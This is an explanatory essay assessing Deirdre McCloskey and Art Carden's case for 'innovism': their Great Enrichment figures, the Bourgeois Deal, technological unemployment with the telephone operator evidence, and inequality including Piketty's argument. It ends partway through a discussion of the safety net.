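# Deirdre McCloskey and Art Carden on innovism, jobs and artificial intelligence

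## What innovism means and how it is supposed to make people rich

"Innovism" is a name for the economic system most people call capitalism. The American economists Deirdre McCloskey and Art Carden prefer it because they think new ideas, not accumulated capital, made the modern world rich. In *Leave Me Alone and I'll Make You Rich* (2020), they argue that real income per person shot up after about 1800 because some societies began to let ordinary people try out new products and methods, and to think well of those who did. They call this rise the Great Enrichment.

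McCloskey, an economic historian, is an emerita professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago and holds a chair at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Carden teaches economics at Samford University in Alabama. Their book, *Leave Me Alone and I'll Make You Rich*, is a short popular version of McCloskey's Bourgeois Era trilogy, some 1,700 pages published between 2006 and 2016 as *The Bourgeois Virtues*, *Bourgeois Dignity* and *Bourgeois Equality*. Carden told Black (2020), who interviewed him for Samford, that McCloskey proposed the project over lunch in Chicago in 2012. A review by the lawyer Richard Godden quotes the preface, where Carden says he wrote the text with McCloskey's "more or less heavy editing" and replaced her scholarly sources with "brief examples and quickie arguments". So most of the detailed evidence is McCloskey's alone, and Carden has not necessarily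 endorsed all of it.

### Why not "capitalism"

Carden and McCloskey (2020), in an article for Cato based on the book, object to the word "capitalism" because it implies that people got rich by piling up capital, such as mills, roads, machines and university degrees. People have always piled up capital. Rome built roads and China built walls, but neither had a Great Enrichment. McCloskey adds in *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment* that medieval European peasants saved a quarter or more of their grain for seed. If investment were enough, growth should have started many centuries earlier.

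Capital also has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of the same kind adds less than the one before. McCloskey told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in July 2026 that a second car is nice, a third is junk and a fourth is a burden. In a textbook formula, output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, which is roughly what economists assume when capital earns a third of national income. Under that formula, raising output 14-fold through capital alone would require about 2,700 times as much capital per worker (14 × 14 × 14), an increase no country has come close to. McCloskey also cites the economist Peter Howitt, who attributes to productivity more than 60 percent of the differences between countries in output per worker and over 90 percent of the differences in growth rates.

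None of this makes capital useless. A power loom embodies an idea, but somebody still has to pay for the loom. McCloskey's claim is about which of them leads: a good idea makes a particular investment worthwhile, and without new ideas the worthwhile investments soon run out. She writes the relation as

Q = I(D, B, R) × F(K, sL)

where Q is national product and F is the ordinary production function of economics, with capital and land K, and labour L multiplied by a skill factor s. The term I stands for innovation. It depends on the dignity a society grants to innovators (D), on their liberty (B) and on the profit or prestige they can expect (R). Because I multiplies the whole of F, a rise in I makes the same workers and machines yield more. McCloskey calls the mathematics a metaphor, which is fair. She leaves the form of I unspecified and has no measurements of D or B, so nobody can use the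 equation to check whether dignity and liberty did the work.

### How large was the Great Enrichment?

The headline figure is a 3,000 percent rise in income, to about 31 times the starting level. The publisher's description of McCloskey and Carden's book gives this figure without naming a place, but their own numbers support it only for rich countries. In the Cato article, they put income worldwide at $3 a day around 1800, in 2008 prices, and at roughly $30 now, or $100 in rich countries. A reader writing at Metaeconomics, an economics website, reports similar figures from the book, with income rising from $3 to $33 for the world and from $3–6 to $130 for the United States. Yet on her website in October 2025, McCloskey applies the 3,000 percent to the average person in the world.

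The standard source for incomes this far back is the Maddison Project, a database of historical national accounts. Bolt and van Zanden (2024) describe its latest version, which runs to 2022, in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022) gives the rise in average income between 1820 and 2018 as 14-fold for the world and 20-fold for most of the developed world. Growth of 2 percent a year from 2018 to 2022 would raise the world figure only to about 15-fold. Visual Capitalist puts the recent world average at $15,212 a year, or about $42 a day.

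| Whose income | Then, per day | Now, per day | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Carden and McCloskey | $3 | $30 | 10 |
| Rich countries now against the world then, Carden and McCloskey | $3 | $100 | 33 |
| World, McCloskey's paper | $2–3 | $45–50 | about 20 |
| World, McCloskey's website | not given | not given | 31 |
| World, Maddison data, 1820–2018 | about $3 | about $42 | 14 |

Dividing $42 by 14 gives $3, so the Maddison data match McCloskey and Carden's figure for the past, allowing for a few years' difference in price base. The two sources differ on the present. For the 3,000 percent rise to hold worldwide, the average person would now need about $93 a day. Most likely, the figure compares a rich country's income today with the whole world's in the past. Even for rich countries it is on the high side, since McCloskey's paper puts Britain and Holland at about $6 a day by 1800.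 The figure fits better over a longer period, as Our World in Data shows English incomes up 29-fold from their average between 1270 and 1650.

The claim in the Cato article that income has risen at least tenfold "even in very poor countries" is also too strong. McCloskey herself compares incomes of $2 or $3 a day in the distant past to those in the Central African Republic today.

All the early numbers are rough. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) warns that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900, and researchers infer much of the pre-industrial record from wages and the growth of towns. McCloskey argues that the data also miss improvements in quality, such as medicine that works. She is probably right, and the true gain may be larger for everybody, but that doesn't justify applying the rich countries' figure to the whole world. The evidence supports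 a worldwide rise of somewhere between tenfold and twentyfold. The exact figure hardly matters for the argument about causes, because even a 14-fold rise is far beyond anything that earlier centuries produced.

### The Bourgeois Deal

Freedom to innovate benefits the innovator. McCloskey and Carden explain everyone else's gains as a bargain in three acts, which they call the Bourgeois Deal.

In the first act, society lets someone try a venture without permission from a guild, an official or an established rival. The innovator bears the loss if the venture fails, but if it succeeds she earns supernormal profit, meaning more than she needs to stay in business. In the second act, other people notice the profit and copy her idea (McCloskey and Carden's examples are the department store and the laptop) or come up with something better, and prices start to fall. By the end of the third act, the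 innovator earns only an ordinary return, and customers get the product cheaply. Carden told Black that profits and losses also guide the whole process, since businesses make more pocket computers when these are profitable and stop making a reformulated Coca-Cola when it loses money.

Older firms, products and some jobs disappear along the way. Economists call this creative destruction, a phrase that McCloskey traces to Werner Sombart and that Joseph Schumpeter made famous. Most new things disappear too. McCloskey notes that American grocers stock tens of thousands of new packaged products every year and that most of them fail.

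The bargain is most likely to break in the second act, because an innovator who has made a fortune would rather not face competitors. McCloskey and Carden acknowledge this temptation by having their innovator wonder aloud whether the government might keep competitors out. Under the deal, society must let the innovator keep the early profit but must not protect that profit later. It is hard to say how long "early" should last. If rivals can copy at once, few people will bother to invent, and if they can never copy, customers never get the cheap version. McCloskey uses calculus as an example. Once Newton and Leibniz had invented it, teaching it to one more person used up nothing, so the best price was zero, but a price of zero gives the next Newton no financial reward. She concludes that economics has no general solution. Elsewhere in the paper she speaks well of short patents, but the principle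 of "leave me alone" doesn't settle how short they should be.

Carden and McCloskey contrast their bargain with four others:

- The Blue-Blood Deal asks people to obey aristocrats because of their birth.
- Under the Bolshevik Deal, people hand over what they produce and the Party decides who gets it.
- The Bismarckian Deal, named after the German chancellor who introduced social insurance, offers the state as provider in place of family and civil society.
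- The Bureaucratic Deal requires a credentialed expert's permission before anyone does anything new.

Carden, writing alone for AIER, a free-market research institute, argues that all four deals have hierarchy in common. They are playful caricatures, each ending with a threat of prison or worse. McCloskey and Carden admit that real places mix the deals, and that Chicago and Alabama have some of all five. This weakens the contrast, because today's rich countries combine open markets with welfare states and licensing offices, and we can't tell from their wealth alone which of these was responsible.

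### How much innovators keep

As evidence that the third act happens, McCloskey and Carden cite William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics. According to their summary of his work, American consumers have received 98 percent of the social gain from innovation since the Second World War, and innovators 2 percent.

The estimate comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A successful innovation lowers the cost of making something. If the innovator keeps the saving, prices fall by less than costs and profit margins widen, but competition can force her to pass the saving on to customers. Nordhaus therefore measured innovators' gains indirectly, by looking for extra profit after productivity growth, and found very little.

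A small example shows how the share can be so low. Suppose an innovation saves society an amount S every year for ever. At a discount rate r (the rate at which future money counts for less than present money) the whole stream is worth S/r today. The innovator begins by taking a share a of the saving, and imitation wears that share away at a rate d per year, so her stream is worth aS/(r + d). Dividing the second amount by the first gives her part of the total:

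a × r/(r + d)

If, for illustration, a is 10 percent, r is 5 percent, d is 20 percent and S is $100 million a year, the innovation is worth $2 billion in all. The innovator gets $10 million a year at first, and her dwindling stream of gains is worth $40 million, or 2 percent of the total.

Nordhaus's own figures are an initial share of about 7 percent, a decay rate of about 20 percent a year, and a final share of 2.2 percent. The simple formula reproduces his result only with a discount rate of about 9 percent; at 5 percent it gives 1.4 percent. Either way, the innovators' share is small, and it is sensitive to how fast rivals catch up. In the illustrative example, slowing the decay from 20 percent a year to 5 percent raises the innovator's share from 2 percent to 5 percent, and with no decay she keeps the full 10 percent.

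The estimate rests on some strong assumptions. Nordhaus chose the decay rate by judgement rather than measuring it directly. Productivity statistics also include gains that no private innovator made, such as those from public research, which makes the innovators' share look smaller. The data stop in 2001, before the rise of the big internet platforms. And the 2 percent is an average over a whole economy, so a few people could still have kept enormous sums. With those reservations, the estimate is good evidence that competition passed most of the gains on to customers in post-war America. It doesn't explain why people started innovating so much more after 1800.

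### Did a change in ideas come first?

The book's answer, in words that Godden quotes, is "a change in ethics and rhetoric and ideology". People came to regard trade and invention as respectable, or at least tolerable. McCloskey calls the political half of this change equality of permission, meaning that everyone may try a venture, whoever their parents were. She distinguishes it from equality of outcome, which she thinks would shrink the economy, and from equality of opportunity, which she thinks is impossible because no government can give every child good parents. A law that bars women from flying airliners violates equality of permission, but a difference in pilots' pay does not.

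Much of her case proceeds by elimination. Whatever caused the Great Enrichment has to fit its date, its place and its size. Property law, thrift and trade are ancient, so they fail on date. Italy had science and Portugal had an empire, and neither country went first. To show how the test of size works, she simplifies a famous calculation by the economic historian Robert Fogel. American railways in 1890 accounted for about 10 percent of national income, they cut costs on their routes by about 50 percent, and they had about half of the transport business. Multiplying the three gives 2.5 percent, or roughly one year's growth. (Fogel, she admits, did not approve of the shortcut.)

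This is a good argument against crediting any single invention. It would take more than a hundred gains the size of the railways, compounded, to multiply income by 14, so the explanation has to cover thousands of people improving thousands of things. Widespread permission would explain that, but so would widespread literacy or a large market. Ruling out alternatives one by one works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the causes did not act together. McCloskey replies that China and the Ottoman Empire had the other ingredients for centuries and lacked only liberalism.

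Merchants could also have won respect because they were getting rich. McCloskey and Carden try to rule this out by finding causes for the new attitudes outside the economy: reading, the Reformation, the Dutch revolt against Spain, and the revolutions in England, America and France. Protestants who chose their own ministers, for instance, got used to taking charge of other things. McCloskey stresses how accidental the change in attitudes was, since a successful Spanish Armada might have stopped it in 1588.

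Holland is an awkward case for McCloskey's argument. She calls liberal thinking the "largely sufficient" cause of the Enrichment, and she told Mounk that Holland was already a liberal society in the sixteenth century. Yet by her own figures the Dutch still lived on about $6 a day in 1800, two centuries later. They were rich for the time, but the Enrichment had not begun there. Perhaps Dutch liberty was too partial or the country too small, in which case liberal ideas were not enough on their own.

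Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, also credits ideas, but mainly scientific ones. He argues that invention kept going because Europeans learned to investigate nature systematically and share the results with craftsmen. McCloskey agreed with Mounk that a lot of innovation now comes from science, but denied that much of it did in the nineteenth century. British laborers dug most of the canals by hand, and in the middle of the century most manufacturing still ran on water power or handicraft. Mounk suggested that builders experimenting with concrete might have been scientific in a looser sense. She answered that people have always experimented, and gave generations of French cooks as her example. So curiosity was not new, but a growing stock of shared, reliable knowledge may have been. Her paper only partly supports her, since she finds some science in 18 of the 40 modern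 innovations on an informal list.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think institutions matter most. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012) they argue that countries prosper when laws and political systems protect property and let most people take part in the economy, and stay poor when a narrow elite uses the state to extract wealth. McCloskey accepts that bad institutions can ruin a country, but argued in a 2021 interview, excerpted on her website, that good ones were commonplace. The framework of English common law was in place by 1272 and changed little until the 1830s, so she thinks it cannot explain a break around 1800. In the early 1970s she had herself set out to show that legal change caused the Enrichment, but found that enclosing the open fields had only modest effects. Yet her paper illustrates liberalism taking hold in Britain with Catholic emancipation, the abolition of slavery and free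 imports of wheat, all of which came through Acts of Parliament. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether belief or law changed first, and nobody has measured the beliefs well enough to settle that.

Robert Allen's explanation is that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with fuel were profitable in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. McCloskey does not criticise Allen by name in the paper, but she attacks this kind of reasoning. She points out that the Chinese and the Romans burned coal too, and that Sweden and the United States went on making iron with charcoal well into the coal age. She also argues that a pound saved on rent is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so expensive labour gives no special reason to invent, and that a small shift in relative prices cannot produce a 3,000 percent rise. The last point is her best,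 because Allen's account may well explain why the first textile machines and steam engines were British without explaining why growth continued for two centuries in countries with quite different prices. Her point about rent and wages is weaker, because Allen's argument requires only that a particular machine was profitable at British prices and unprofitable at French ones.

Reviewers of the book have mostly not addressed this dispute. The extracts the publisher reprints, which were chosen to sell copies, focus on its style and scope. The reviewer for EH.Net, an economic historians' site, praises its clear prose. The economist Diane Coyle thinks opinion is rightly moving towards more state intervention, and recommends taking the book's arguments seriously for that reason. Godden does address the causes of enrichment and finds McCloskey's case persuasive. He also points out factual slips (John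 Newton, the slave trader turned clergyman, was not a Quaker), and thinks McCloskey and Carden dismiss government intervention without properly arguing against it. He refers readers who want the fuller case to *Bourgeois Equality*.

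## Why the authors do not expect machines to cause lasting unemployment

The third act of the Bourgeois Deal benefits customers but hurts the people who made the products those customers stop buying. The deal, as McCloskey and Carden set it out in their book, offers those people cheaper goods and the freedom to try something else, but no right to keep their jobs. The fuller argument that new work will turn up, including its arithmetic and policy advice, is McCloskey's alone. She made it in *The Myth of Technological Unemployment*, a 2017 article for the libertarian magazine Reason, published three years before the book.

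Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work people used to do. McCloskey notes that David Ricardo and John Maynard Keynes both expected it, and she thinks both were wrong.

### From better tools to new jobs

McCloskey reasons that a worker with a better tool produces more in an hour, so each unit costs less to make. Competition then pushes the price down. Customers have money left over, and the firms where they spend it need staff.

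Suppose 1,000 people a year buy a car for $20,000, and robots let the factory cut the price to $16,000. If the same 1,000 people buy cars, they have $4 million left to spend elsewhere. At $80,000 of sales per worker, that spending supports 50 jobs in restaurants, dental surgeries or wherever else the money goes. If the lower price also attracts new buyers, the factory keeps more of its staff.

McCloskey expects some car workers to move up to monitoring the robots and others to leave the industry, and she expects their wages to buy more because cars are cheap. If the new job pays less, she thinks it is probably because a union had pushed the old wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, at car buyers' expense. The union leader Walter Reuther is said to have asked a Ford manager how he would get the robots to buy Fords. McCloskey rejects this objection because car workers are a trivial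 share of car buyers, so their lost wages can't make the market for cars collapse.

The chain depends on prices falling. The new jobs may also appear in a different place from the old ones and suit different people. McCloskey accepts that they may appear elsewhere, since her article opens with manufacturing jobs leaving Youngstown, Ohio, for cities such as Houston and Chattanooga.

### The historical record

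McCloskey's main evidence is that earlier inventions did not cause mass unemployment, though they should have many times over if the fear were sound. Farming employed about 80 percent of American workers in 1800 and employs about 2 percent today, yet the other 78 percent are not idle. In the late 1940s AT&T alone had 350,000 manual telephone operators. Video stores employed well over 100,000 people in 2000, and their former clerks are not visibly destitute today.

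McCloskey exaggerates when she says that elevator operators lost their jobs "by the hundreds of thousands" in the 1950s. The United States had only a little over 110,000 of them in 1950, according to Conversable Economist's *Is Job Disruption Historically Low in the US Economy?* (2017). The error doesn't weaken her argument, because those operators did not become a permanent class of unemployed.

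A more serious limitation is that we can learn little from the farm figures about a farmer who has to give up farming at 50. The fall of 78 percentage points over some 217 years averages about a third of a point a year. At that pace, much of the change can happen as farmers' children choose other work.

### The arithmetic of vanishing jobs

McCloskey then turns from whole occupations to ordinary turnover. Every month, she writes, about 1.7 million of America's 160 million civilian jobs vanish, which is 1.06 percent. Suppose that nobody who loses a job ever finds another, and that the remaining jobs go on vanishing at the same rate. After n months the share of workers without a job is

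1 − (1 − 1.7/160)^n

After 36 months the idle share would be 32 percent, close to the "third of the labor force" that McCloskey says would be idle in just a few years. After ten years it would be 72 percent. Nothing like this has happened, so most people who lose a job must find another.

McCloskey gives no source for the 1.7 million, but it matches the number of layoffs and discharges in the government's monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) also reports 1.7 million for November 2025. Webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports the latest figure, 1.6 million for October 2026. That is about 1 percent of jobs, a rate that Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, describes as near historic lows. At 1 percent a month,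 McCloskey's calculation gives 30 percent idle after three years.

McCloskey says these positions are "no longer available", but JOLTS does not measure whether a position disappears. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts closures and eliminated posts, but also firings for cause, seasonal jobs that end, and layoffs of more than seven days. A shop that fires a rude salesman usually hires a replacement. So fewer than 1.7 million jobs a month disappear for good, and technology accounts for only some of those.

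She is right that the monthly jobs report doesn't show most of the movement. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and the October layoffs were nearly 19 times that number. But high turnover among workers who can do the same job elsewhere, such as a waiter whose restaurant closes, is weak evidence about what happens to workers who have to learn a new occupation because their old one has disappeared.

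The calculation also rules out only the extreme possibility that nobody ever gets rehired. If 2 percent of those 1.7 million people never worked again, that would be 34,000 people a month and about 4 million over ten years, or 2.5 percent of the workforce. Many of them might not show up in the unemployment rate, which counts only people looking for work. The national totals could therefore look healthy while a minority suffered badly, and researchers would have to follow individuals to find out whether that happens.

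### What happened to the telephone operators

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross did this for one of McCloskey's examples. Their paper *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021) describes how AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate its operators' work. But the change in any one town was abrupt. Until the "cutover", an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard; afterward, callers turned a dial and a mechanical switch made the connection.

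For *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to find out when places switched to dial telephone service. They focused on about 2,850 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Because similar places often switched years apart, they could compare women in places that had switched with women in places that had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

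Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators by linking each woman's census record to her record ten years later. Many women had changed their names on marrying, so they used family trees from a genealogy website to find them. They also matched operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, to separate the effect of the cutover from other changes in the town. For women who came of age later, they compared whole age groups before and after each cutover.

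A cutover quickly reduced the number of young operators in a town by 50 to 80 percent. The women already in the job fared worse than those who came after them.

| Effect of a cutover | Existing operators, ten years later | Later cohorts of women aged 16–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely | 0.7 points less likely |
| Working at all | 4 points less likely | no detectable change |
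| Typical pay in their occupation, if working | 5–6 percent lower | 1 percent lower |

The loss fell most heavily on older operators. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, a cutover made moving to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. Pay here means an occupation's typical earnings in 1940, not the women's own wages, so the estimate misses any loss of pay within an occupation.

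Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of displaced operators. Of 78 operators in two cities, 18 were back at the telephone company a year after being displaced, 33 had jobs in other industries, and the other 27 had neither. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

McCloskey's explanation for pay cuts, that the old wage contained a union premium, doesn't fit this case well, because company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s. It seems more likely that the women's pay fell because they had spent years learning skills nobody needed any more.

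Later cohorts did much better. Women who might have become operators went into secretarial work, which paid about the same, or into restaurants, which paid less. The estimated effect on their employment is close to zero but imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9, which just includes a loss as large as the missing operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign of lower wages, though they could not rule out changes of 10 percent in either direction.

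McCloskey's own example supports her conclusion about total employment reasonably well, but not her explanation of it. AT&T usually raised its rates when it introduced dial service, so calls did not become cheaper, and dialing saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Customers therefore had no windfall to spend elsewhere. The new secretarial jobs appeared mostly in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new work for women who would otherwise have become telephone operators.

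### Longer losses

Operators were mostly young, and many would have left paid work within a few years anyway. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied people with more to lose. They used Pennsylvania administrative records to follow workers who left distressed firms, mostly in the early 1980s, after at least six years with the same employer. Long-run losses averaged 25 percent of earnings a year, and were large even for people who found jobs at similar firms. Declining demand and foreign competition caused many of these job losses, so the figure does not measure the effect of machines. But the results show that a worker can find a new job, and so count as a success in McCloskey's arithmetic, yet remain much poorer.

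Workers can also wait generations to benefit from innovation. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent, with much of the difference going to profits. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, find faster wage growth in the early decades, so the size of the gap is in dispute. But if Allen is even roughly right, better tools raised output for about two working lifetimes before they did much for the people using them. McCloskey's claim that innovation raises real wages is true of the two centuries since 1800 as a whole, but it is much less certain for any particular thirty years.

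### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model explains why the outcome can vary. They treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. Higher productivity can offset displacement by increasing demand for the tasks people still do. Employers can also offset it by inventing new tasks in which people have the advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

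A simplified calculation shows how the balance works. Labour's total pay is

W = s × Y

where Y is national income and s is the share of it that goes to workers. Suppose automation cuts s from 60 to 57 percent. Income must then rise by 5.3 percent just to keep total pay where it was. A machine that is far better than the workers it replaces might achieve that. A machine that is only slightly better might raise income by 1 percent, and total pay would fall by about 4 percent. In that case only new tasks can rescue the workers, by bringing s back up to about 59.4 percent.

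McCloskey relies mainly on the productivity effect. That effect was small for the dial telephone, and reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, seems to have offset the lost jobs instead. Feigenbaum and Gross explain that when automation makes workers abundant and therefore cheaper, employers have less reason to replace more of them and more reason to find new uses for them.

This incentive is not always enough. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after a cutover. Displacement also tended to outpace reinstatement in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men and had less use for typists. McCloskey's historical record is good evidence that reinstatement has usually kept up with displacement in the United States over the long run. She treats that outcome as close to a law, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account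 it depends on how good the new machines are and how much employers want the displaced workers.

### Job protection and retraining

McCloskey's policy advice follows from her confidence that new work will appear. She writes that we could save every existing job by stopping all innovation, but then everyone's income would stay the same forever, which would suit people who are comfortable now but not those who are poor or young. She sees laws that make it hard to dismiss people as a milder version of the same mistake, because they protect workers who already have jobs and make employers wary of hiring. She cites youth unemployment of 50 percent among Greeks and black South Africans as evidence.

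The mechanism is plausible, but those are poor examples because neither figure isolates the effect of dismissal laws. Greece was still recovering from one of the deepest slumps any rich country has had in peacetime, and black South Africans faced the effects of apartheid on schooling and on where people could live.

McCloskey also argues that the government cannot subsidise 1.7 million people a month. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her article. If most of those people soon find work, the government can afford to help them in the meantime, and far fewer than 1.7 million have lasting losses.

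McCloskey objects to government-directed retraining because officials in Washington don't know the future and will train machinists for companies that won't exist. She thinks workers know better, and points to the hundreds of thousands who moved to North Dakota during its oil boom. The telephone study gives her some support, since displaced operators, especially those over 20, were somewhat more likely than others to move away.

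The evidence on training programmes is better than she implies. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of government employment programmes. On average the programmes had almost no effect in the first year, but results improved after two or three years, with larger gains from programmes that built skills. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied an American scheme that offers training and extended benefits to people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved cases more readily than others, so similar workers got different decisions largely by luck. Workers whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

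Workers in that scheme generally chose their own courses, though officials had to approve them. McCloskey may therefore be right that officials are bad at picking occupations for other people. She concludes that workers need "liberty, not government programs", but Hyman's results suggest that public money can help them use that liberty.

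## Inequality and state direction of innovation

Even if every displaced worker finds a good new job, the Bourgeois Deal lets some people become enormously rich. Carden and McCloskey don't think this matters much. They cite the economist Thomas Sowell's point that people live on real income, not income shares. A cleaner whose real pay doubles can buy twice as much, even if a software founder's fortune has grown a hundredfold.

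### Real incomes and shares

They also think the poor have gained most in the things that matter. They quote Joseph Schumpeter's remark that Queen Elizabeth I owned silk stockings, and that capitalism's achievement was to bring them within reach of factory girls. World life expectancy rose from 29 years in 1770 to 71 in 2014. In a 2014 blog post, the economist John Cochrane, an admirer, sums up McCloskey's view that growth has brought much greater equality in consumption and health.

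This argument is persuasive over two centuries. But it assumes that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is also the basis of an old economic argument for redistribution.

McCloskey answers that redistribution cannot help the poor as much as growth does. In *Growth, Not Forced Equality, Saves the Poor*, a 2016 article for the New York Times, she calculated that taking all the money from the top 20 percent and giving it to the other 80 percent would make them only 25 percent better off. That calculation is wrong. Twenty divided by 80 is 25 percent, so her figure would hold only if the top fifth received a fifth of all income. In the United States they receive about half, so the transfer would roughly double everyone else's income. She is right, though, that it would work only once, because people won't keep earning money that the state will take. A doubling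 is also small compared with the 14-fold rise in world income since 1820.

Most people would like to be better off within their own lifetimes, though, and over a few decades redistribution can compete with growth as a way to raise incomes. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the top 1 percent of American households received 18 percent of income before means-tested transfers and federal taxes, and the lowest fifth received 4 percent. Moving 4 percentage points from the top 1 percent to the lowest fifth would double the lowest fifth's income and still leave the top 1 percent with 14 times the average. Growth of 2 percent a year takes 35 years to double an income. The transfer would reduce effort and investment somewhat, and the disagreement is mainly about how much.

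Carden and McCloskey are right that a group can lose share and still gain income, as the American record since 1979 shows. The top 1 percent's share of income before transfers and taxes doubled from 9 to 18 percent, while the lowest fifth's share slipped from 5 to 4 percent. Yet the Tax Foundation reports from the same data that average real income after transfers and taxes doubled for the lowest fifth, while rising by about 65 percent for the middle three-fifths and 144 percent for the top fifth.

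However, much of the gain at the bottom came from the government. If the lowest fifth's income before transfers in 1979 is set at 100, it was 145 in 2019, according to an earlier edition of the Budget Office's report, and a little lower in 2022. Between 1979 and 2022, Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and its sister scheme for children grew from 9 percent of the group's income before transfers to 48 percent, or from 9 points to nearly 70. Health cover therefore added about 60 points, while income before transfers added at most 45, some of which was Social Security and Medicare.

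The Budget Office's figures count Medicaid at its cost, though a patient might have preferred a smaller sum in cash. They also don't reflect that some people would have earned more without the programmes. Still, the best recent American evidence that the poor have gained is partly evidence for what McCloskey and Carden call the Bismarckian Deal.

Shares of income also affect real income when the supply of something is fixed. If rich buyers bid up flats in central London, a nurse may have to live further out even though her pay has kept up with prices in general. McCloskey told Mounk that interventions in the market are entirely to blame for housing scarcity, so she would let people build more. That would lower rents, but there still wouldn't be room for everyone in the centre.

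### Piketty on wealth that lasts

The French economist Thomas Piketty has a different reason to care about shares. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) he argues that the return on wealth, r, usually exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g, so large fortunes outgrow the incomes of people who work. If an owner saves a fraction s of her returns, her fortune after t years has grown, relative to average income, by a factor of

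((1 + s × r) / (1 + g))^t

If the fortune returns 5 percent a year, four-fifths of that return is saved, and average income grows 1.5 percent a year, the fortune grows about 3.4-fold relative to average income in 50 years, and her heirs need not work. Piketty thinks wealth concentrated this way gives its owners enough political influence to threaten democracy. He proposes a progressive wealth tax, ideally a worldwide one.

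In *Measured, Unmeasured, Mismeasured, and Unjustified Pessimism*, McCloskey (2014) replies that, by Piketty's own data, inequality has risen only recently and only in some countries. She adds that families continually leave and join the ranks of the rich, and that Piketty overlooks the new firms that compete with old money. Under the formula, a dynasty can be fragile. If three heirs split the fortune in the example, each is only about 12 percent further ahead of average income than the founder was.

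*The mismeasure of Capital*, a response in the journal that published McCloskey's review of Piketty, rejects her three main arguments. She wants Piketty to count human capital (skills and education) as wealth, which would make ownership look far more equal because workers own their skills. That makes sense for measuring who can earn a living, but people can't leave their skills to their heirs or sell them to buy a newspaper. She also says he ignores how high prices lead to new supply, which stops the owners of scarce things from getting richer indefinitely. Piketty does allow for this in at least one passage, quoted in another critique, *The Rhetoric of McCloskey*, where he says that the future wealth of oil states depends on new deposits and on how fast people learn to live without petroleum.

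Her third argument is that poverty, not inequality, is the problem. Whether she is right depends largely on whether wealth buys power, and wealth has become more concentrated. The top 1 percent of American households owned 31.7 percent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90 percent. CBS News reports that this was the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. In the first quarter of 2026 the top 1 percent held about $55 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve data page *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (FRED, 2026), which was 10.5 percent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three good years for shares, after several years in which wealth inequality was flat. The record share is therefore consistent with Piketty's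 worry but is weak evidence for his mechanism, and a fall in the stock market could reverse the rise.

Turnover among the rich doesn't answer the point about politics, because new billionaires can lobby as well as old ones. The evidence on whether they get their way is mixed. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that, across 1,779 policy questions, the wishes of affluent Americans predicted what Congress and the president then did, while those of average Americans hardly predicted it. But in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the rest.

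### The safety net

McCloskey partly shares this worry. She told Mounk in July 2026 that she would join her left-wing friends in protesting against corporations and the rich taking over government. But she disagrees with them about the remedy, because she thinks asking the government to stop the takeover puts "the fox in charge of the henhouse".

Mounk asked McCloskey about education and social insurance. He borrowed an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a hundred-yard dash is perfectly fair but the winner gets great riches and the last three runners are shot. Nobody would call that a good arrangement just because everyone had the same rules. Even most libertarians, Mounk said, don't want an eight-year-old to go without learning to read because her parents won't pay. They might prefer vouchers, but they accept that the state should pay. He asked whether we could remove arbitrary masters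 and also protect people against disability, unemployment and a destitute old age.

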